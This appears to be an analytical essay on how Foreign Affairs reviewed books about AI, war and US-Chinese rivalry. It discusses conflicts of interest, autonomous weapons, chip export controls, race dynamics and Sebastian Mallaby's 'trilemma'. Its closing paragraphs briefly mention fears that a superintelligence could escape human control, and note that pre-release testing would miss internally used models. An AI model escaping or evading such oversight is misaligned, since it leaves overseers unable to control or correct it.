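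Suleyman's position could bias the book in more than one way. A founder who calls AI powerful enough to threaten the nation-state is also telling investors that it is powerful. Regulation can also help established companies. A compulsory $5 million audit would take half of one percent of a $1 billion budget but half of a $10 million one, so the larger company might welcome a rule that ruins its small competitors. But warnings can also frighten customers and invite laws that a founder would rather avoid, which is some reason to believe Suleyman. His job doesn't settle whether he is right, but it gives readers a reason to want to hear the case against bans from someone else as well.

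A capsule review has room to mention an author's background. In the May/June 2022 issue, Andrew Moravcsik began his review of a book by the British politician Penny Mordaunt by describing her as a former public relations professional and a rising cabinet minister. He then called her plan for the country "internally contradictory" and said it avoided hard choices.

Several of these authors also wrote for *Foreign Affairs*. Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published an essay on governing AI in the September/October 2023 issue, just as Suleyman's book came out. They proposed, among other things, an international body modeled partly on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Eichengreen, who has spent much of his career studying international finance, would have been an unusually good critic of that idea, but his capsule review mentions international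 cooperation only in general terms. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote about arms control for AI that October. Schmidt later wrote about new military technology with Mark Milley, a retired general, and their author note mentions *The Age of AI*. The January/February 2023 issue had a review essay about Kissinger by Jessica Mathews.

The November/December 2023 issue carried an advertisement for *The Coming Wave*, one issue before Eichengreen praised the book. Publishers naturally advertise foreign policy books to foreign policy readers, even if the timing looks bad. Contributors and favored authors also overlap on subjects other than AI. The historian Stephen Kotkin wrote an essay for the May/June 2022 issue, and according to the contributors' page, the second volume of his Stalin biography had won a book award from CFR, the journal's publisher.

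Finding out whether such ties affect reviews would require comparing several years of verdicts on books by contributors and advertisers with verdicts on other books. One favorable capsule review among many can't prove or rule out favoritism. The effect on subscribers is easier to see. In three consecutive issues, they could read Suleyman's proposals in his own essay, see an advertisement for his book, and then read Eichengreen's approving summary of it, which included no objections.

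## AI as a contest between states: books on war and on US-Chinese rivalry

Suleyman worried about a technology that would spread to everyone. Other books describe governments competing over AI, either to win wars or to get ahead of a rival power. Lawrence Freedman, the journal's regular reviewer of military books, covers the books on war, while economists and outside specialists have reviewed those on rivalry.

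### Freedman on weapons and the people who use them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In *Army of None*, a review for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2018) wrote that Paul Scharre's book of the same name examines the military and moral consequences of giving machines this power. Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, spends little time on whether anyone will build such weapons and, according to Ricks (2018) in *Fighting Wars Past, Present and Future*, thinks they already exist. One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, searches for enemy radar and dives into what it finds.

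Scharre's employer, the Center for a New American Security, reproduces three sentences of Freedman's 2018 capsule review. In them, Freedman writes that Scharre "has thought more than most" about the subject and that his analysis is comprehensive and gets past "the clichés of 'killer robots.'" The rest is description, including a mention of campaigners who want a ban, and Freedman doesn't say whether he agrees with them.

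He sees the danger in how people and machines work together, including "human fallibilities." Two cases from Scharre's book show the difficulty. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews trusted a system that had mistaken allied aircraft for enemy missiles, and they shot down a British jet and an American one. A rule requiring human approval therefore helps much less when operators believe a false warning than when they question it, as Petrov did.

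Scharre's next book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about national power. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he expects four things to decide the US-Chinese rivalry: data, computing power, talent and institutions. Training an AI system takes data and computing power, which mostly means specialized chips. Talented people design the system, and institutions such as companies, universities and armies make it useful. Scharre thinks American universities and technology companies are winning the competition for talent, and he wants more money for the universities.

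A LessWrong reviewer asked why Scharre calls these battlegrounds, when "resources" would be a better word. The question is fair because on a battleground one side gains what the other loses, which is roughly true of a scarce chip but not of a public data set that both sides can copy.

No *Foreign Affairs* review of *Four Battlegrounds* has turned up, so there is no verdict of Freedman's to report on it.

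### King's military-tech complex

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, thinks talk of automated war is close to science fiction. In *AI, Automation, and War*, King (2025) argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data faster than people can, and will continue to do so. It helps them find targets, plan operations and carry out cyberattacks, while people still command. To use AI well, armed forces are bringing civilian engineers into their headquarters. King calls this partnership a "military-tech complex" and expects it to become as powerful as the military-industrial complex of the last century.

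Freedman (2026) reviewed King's *AI, Automation, and War* in the March/April issue. The library abstract of the capsule review summarizes King's argument and contains no judgment by Freedman. According to the abstract, King argues that social and political factors shape military AI more than the technology does. Military contracts helped start the digital revolution, and armed forces came to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose global commercial interests complicate their dealings with the military. Commanders can't order a company to keep a system running, as they could a subordinate, if its customers or employees object. In 2018, for instance, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its employees protested.

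A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) found a problem in King's own evidence from Gaza. An Israeli system called Gospel raised the number of targets from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day. Another, Lavender, raised it to 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before authorizing a strike. At that speed, one officer could approve a full day's targets in less than two and a half hours.

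King could reply that commanders chose how little checking to require, which supports his claim that institutions shape what AI does. However, this only weakly supports his other claim, that AI remains a tool for human decisions, because an officer who checks only the target's sex has left the rest of the decision to the software.

It is hard to say whether Freedman's view changed over these eight years. His two capsules stress different dangers, human error in 2018 and dependence on companies in 2026, but the difference may only reflect the books he was reviewing. He doubted futuristic forecasts before he wrote either capsule. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Schake describes Freedman's earlier book, *The Future of War*, as a study of why people so often predicted war wrongly. Those errors are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about killer robots and, equally, confident forecasts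 that commanders will stay in charge.

Freedman has also written for an anthology on the "AI arms race," which the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published in June. Its contributors, including Diane Coyle, who reviewed *Power and Progress* for the journal, question whether "race" is the right word for what the United States and China are doing.

### "AI Superpowers"

The journal had published a similar complaint in November 2018. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reviewed *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China. Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. The reviewers disagreed with the part of the book that made this prediction, which was getting all the attention, but liked the other two parts.

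Lee had two main reasons. First, he thought deep learning was a single breakthrough that researchers had largely finished, so success would now depend on entrepreneurs putting it to use. Chinese entrepreneurs were good at this because they competed fiercely. Second, he thought that once a company has enough engineers and computing power, the quality of its system depends on how much data it has, and China was "the Saudi Arabia of data."

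Zwetsloot and colleagues answered that deep learning had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations, and that these were still coming. They added that data is mostly useful for questions about the same kind of thing. Records of what Chinese consumers read help a company predict what they will read next, but don't help an army much. Insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat, said the company struggled to combine data from its departments.

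Their best evidence was that China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which analysts had cited as a sign of strength, had invested only $12 billion, or 8 percent of the total, since 2014. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

The reviewers have done well on this question. They quoted Eric Schmidt's 2017 prediction that China would be better than the United States at AI by 2025, but in June 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, still put Chinese developers about eight months behind. The chatbots released after the review learned mainly from public internet text, which companies in either country could collect, so China's payment records mattered less than Lee expected. Still, eight months is a small lead, so Lee was not far off in saying that China would "match or even overtake" the United States.

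Lee and the reviewers both paid too little attention to chips. Lee lists China's strengths as data, entrepreneurs, scientists and friendly policy, and leaves out computing power, one of Scharre's four resources. The reviewers mentioned chips mainly as an example of a government plan that had underdelivered.

Lee himself thought the main threat from AI was social and political collapse caused by unemployment and inequality. He predicted that within a couple of decades it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50 percent of American jobs. The reviewers called this part of the book excellent and didn't question the job forecast, though they did compare the announced size of China's semiconductor fund with the amount it had invested.

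One of the three reviewers, Jeffrey Ding, later wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). No review of it in *Foreign Affairs* has turned up. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), Ding argues that a country rises more by spreading a general-purpose technology such as electricity through its whole economy than by dominating a few leading industries. This gives some support to Lee, who also thought that using AI would matter more than inventing it.

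### Chips and cables as weapons

In October 2022, the month Chris Miller published *Chip War*, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Miller's history of the semiconductor industry explains why these restrictions could hurt China. A few companies, most of them in Taiwan, the United States and allied countries, make the best chips and the machines that produce them, and China spends more on imported chips than on imported oil.

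Barry Eichengreen reviewed Miller's book in February 2023. According to a secondhand summary of his short review, he praised the storytelling but noted that Miller had finished writing before the new restrictions. The book therefore didn't conclude whether they would work, or whether they might push China to subsidize its chipmakers more or use force against Taiwan. Miller could hardly have assessed a policy that didn't exist yet, but these are the right questions. Eichengreen didn't ask similar questions about Suleyman's audits.

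*Foreign Affairs* put the book on its list of the best books of 2022, and the Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes the journal, gave it a book award in 2023. Gideon Rose, a former editor of the journal, chaired the award jury.

Eichengreen's questions about the chip restrictions apply to economic weapons more generally. In *The American Way of Economic War*, a review essay published online in December 2023, Krugman (2024) calls *Underground Empire*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, "revelatory." He begins with a company in Peru that wants to do business with one in Malaysia. Their payment and messages, he explains, will almost certainly pass through the United States or institutions it substantially controls, so Washington can watch the deal and, if it wants, stop it.

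The United States has this power for two reasons. Much of the world's trade is in dollars, so banks everywhere have to follow American rules. Most of the world's fiber-optic cables also run through the United States, where, as Krugman describes, the National Security Agency can read the traffic. The government can use what it learns from spying to decide whom to punish, and then punish them through the banks.

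Restricting chips works in a similar way. Factories in other countries depend on American software and machinery, so Washington can tell a manufacturer in Taiwan which Chinese customers to refuse. But blocking a payment takes effect immediately and can be undone just as fast, while denying chips works slowly and gives the target years to build its own factories.

The subtitle of Krugman's essay asks whether Washington is overusing its most powerful weapons. Farrell and Newman (2025) returned to this problem in a cover story for the journal, arguing that other countries have started to use economic weapons against the United States, as it did against them. In 2025, for example, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American car and weapons manufacturers need.

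### Falling behind or rushing ahead

These books give a strong reason to worry about falling behind. Lee says that AI tends toward monopoly, because the best product attracts the most users, whose data make it better. A country without its own leading companies would have to rely on foreign ones. Krugman shows what a government can do to foreigners who rely on companies it controls, and the United States has already done this to other countries.

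On the other side, Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or to spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. They mention these risks in one sentence and don't explain why exaggerating China's strength would make them worse.

Suppose an official can deploy a weapon now or test it for another year. Deploying now carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. Testing gives the rival a chance to get ahead, which would do 40 units of harm. If the official thinks that chance is 25 percent, the expected harm from waiting is 10 units, so the official deploys. If the official thinks it is 5 percent, the expected harm is only 2 units, so the official finishes the tests.

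An exaggerated estimate of the rival can therefore be enough to cause an accident. The rival's officials then see an untested weapon in the field, raise their own estimate and make the same calculation. Talk of a race can become self-fulfilling in this way. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors to the Cambridge anthology stress this danger.

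But underestimating the rival also does harm. If the true chance is 25 percent and the official believes it is 5, the official waits, saving 5 units and losing 10. So the argument against racing depends partly on who is right about China, and the 2018 reviewers had good reason to test Lee's claims about data and state funding as well as warn against a race.

The journal's reviewers mostly emphasized the second worry. In 2018, Zwetsloot and colleagues criticized Lee for encouraging the race, and Eichengreen later asked whether chip restrictions might provoke China. None of them recommended ignoring the competition, and Zwetsloot and colleagues wanted the United States to fund basic research and stop illicit technology transfer.

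### Mallaby's trilemma

Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, the editor of *Foreign Affairs*, interviewed Mallaby on June 24, 2026, about his book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, and an essay he had written for the journal. CFR posted the conversation in July as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), with a machine-made transcript.

Kurtz-Phelan called the book "excellent" and "fantastic" in an interview rather than a review. Hosts usually say such things to their guests, and this guest was a colleague at CFR and a regular contributor, so the praise shouldn't count as the journal's verdict on the book.

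Mallaby and Kurtz-Phelan describe the trilemma slightly differently. Mallaby says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. Kurtz-Phelan treats the lead over China as a result of innovation, and makes preventing a national security catastrophe a separate goal. Kurtz-Phelan's version fits Mallaby's argument better, because Mallaby is willing to give up some of the lead to prevent a catastrophe.

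Mallaby rejects what he calls the "singularity delusion," the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins for good because each model will then build a better one. He argues that companies and armies adopt new systems slowly, with a lot of caution and internal politics, so having the best model in a laboratory won't decide the contest. On a visit to China, he was impressed by how people used AI, for instance to inspect bullet trains.

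This is a good argument about economic growth, but it doesn't really answer the singularity theory. A company that uses its model to write the next model doesn't have to wait for a hospital or an army to adopt anything. Mallaby would need to show that AI research inside the companies will also be slow.

He warns most about criminals and terrorists getting powerful AI. He expects a Chinese company to match Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at hacking, within about a year, and to release the weights so that anyone can run it. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off attackers who used their models against targets in Mexico, but nobody has such a "kill switch" for an open-weight model. He therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits, much as the superpowers agreed on nuclear nonproliferation, and he would relax some chip controls to get a deal.

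He is less worried about China becoming stronger. He argues that a more equal balance in AI might even be stabilizing, since the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when it had a monopoly. But that happened in only one war, and the United States kept its monopoly for four more years without using the bomb again. Governments could also count missiles, at least roughly, but they can't count AI systems, as Kissinger and Schmidt point out.

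Mallaby used to support the chip controls. He told The Wire China that in January 2023 he thought they might keep the most advanced AI from China, but by 2026 he was arguing that they had failed. An eight-month gap is smaller than he had hoped. But to know whether the controls failed, we would have to know how close Chinese companies would have come without them. His bargain is also risky, because better chips would help those companies build the dangerous open model sooner if the talks broke down.

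Mallaby's own book ends with a different danger. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), he concludes that competition has overridden promises about safety, including those made by people who feared that a superintelligence would escape human control and cause extinction. In the interview, Kurtz-Phelan refers to "some of the more outlandish" risks from science fiction and then asks about regulation. Mallaby proposes a federal agency that would test every frontier model before release and block any that helped people build bioweapons or attack computer networks. Such a test would catch many kinds of misuse but wouldn't cover a model that a company never releases and uses only to build the next one.
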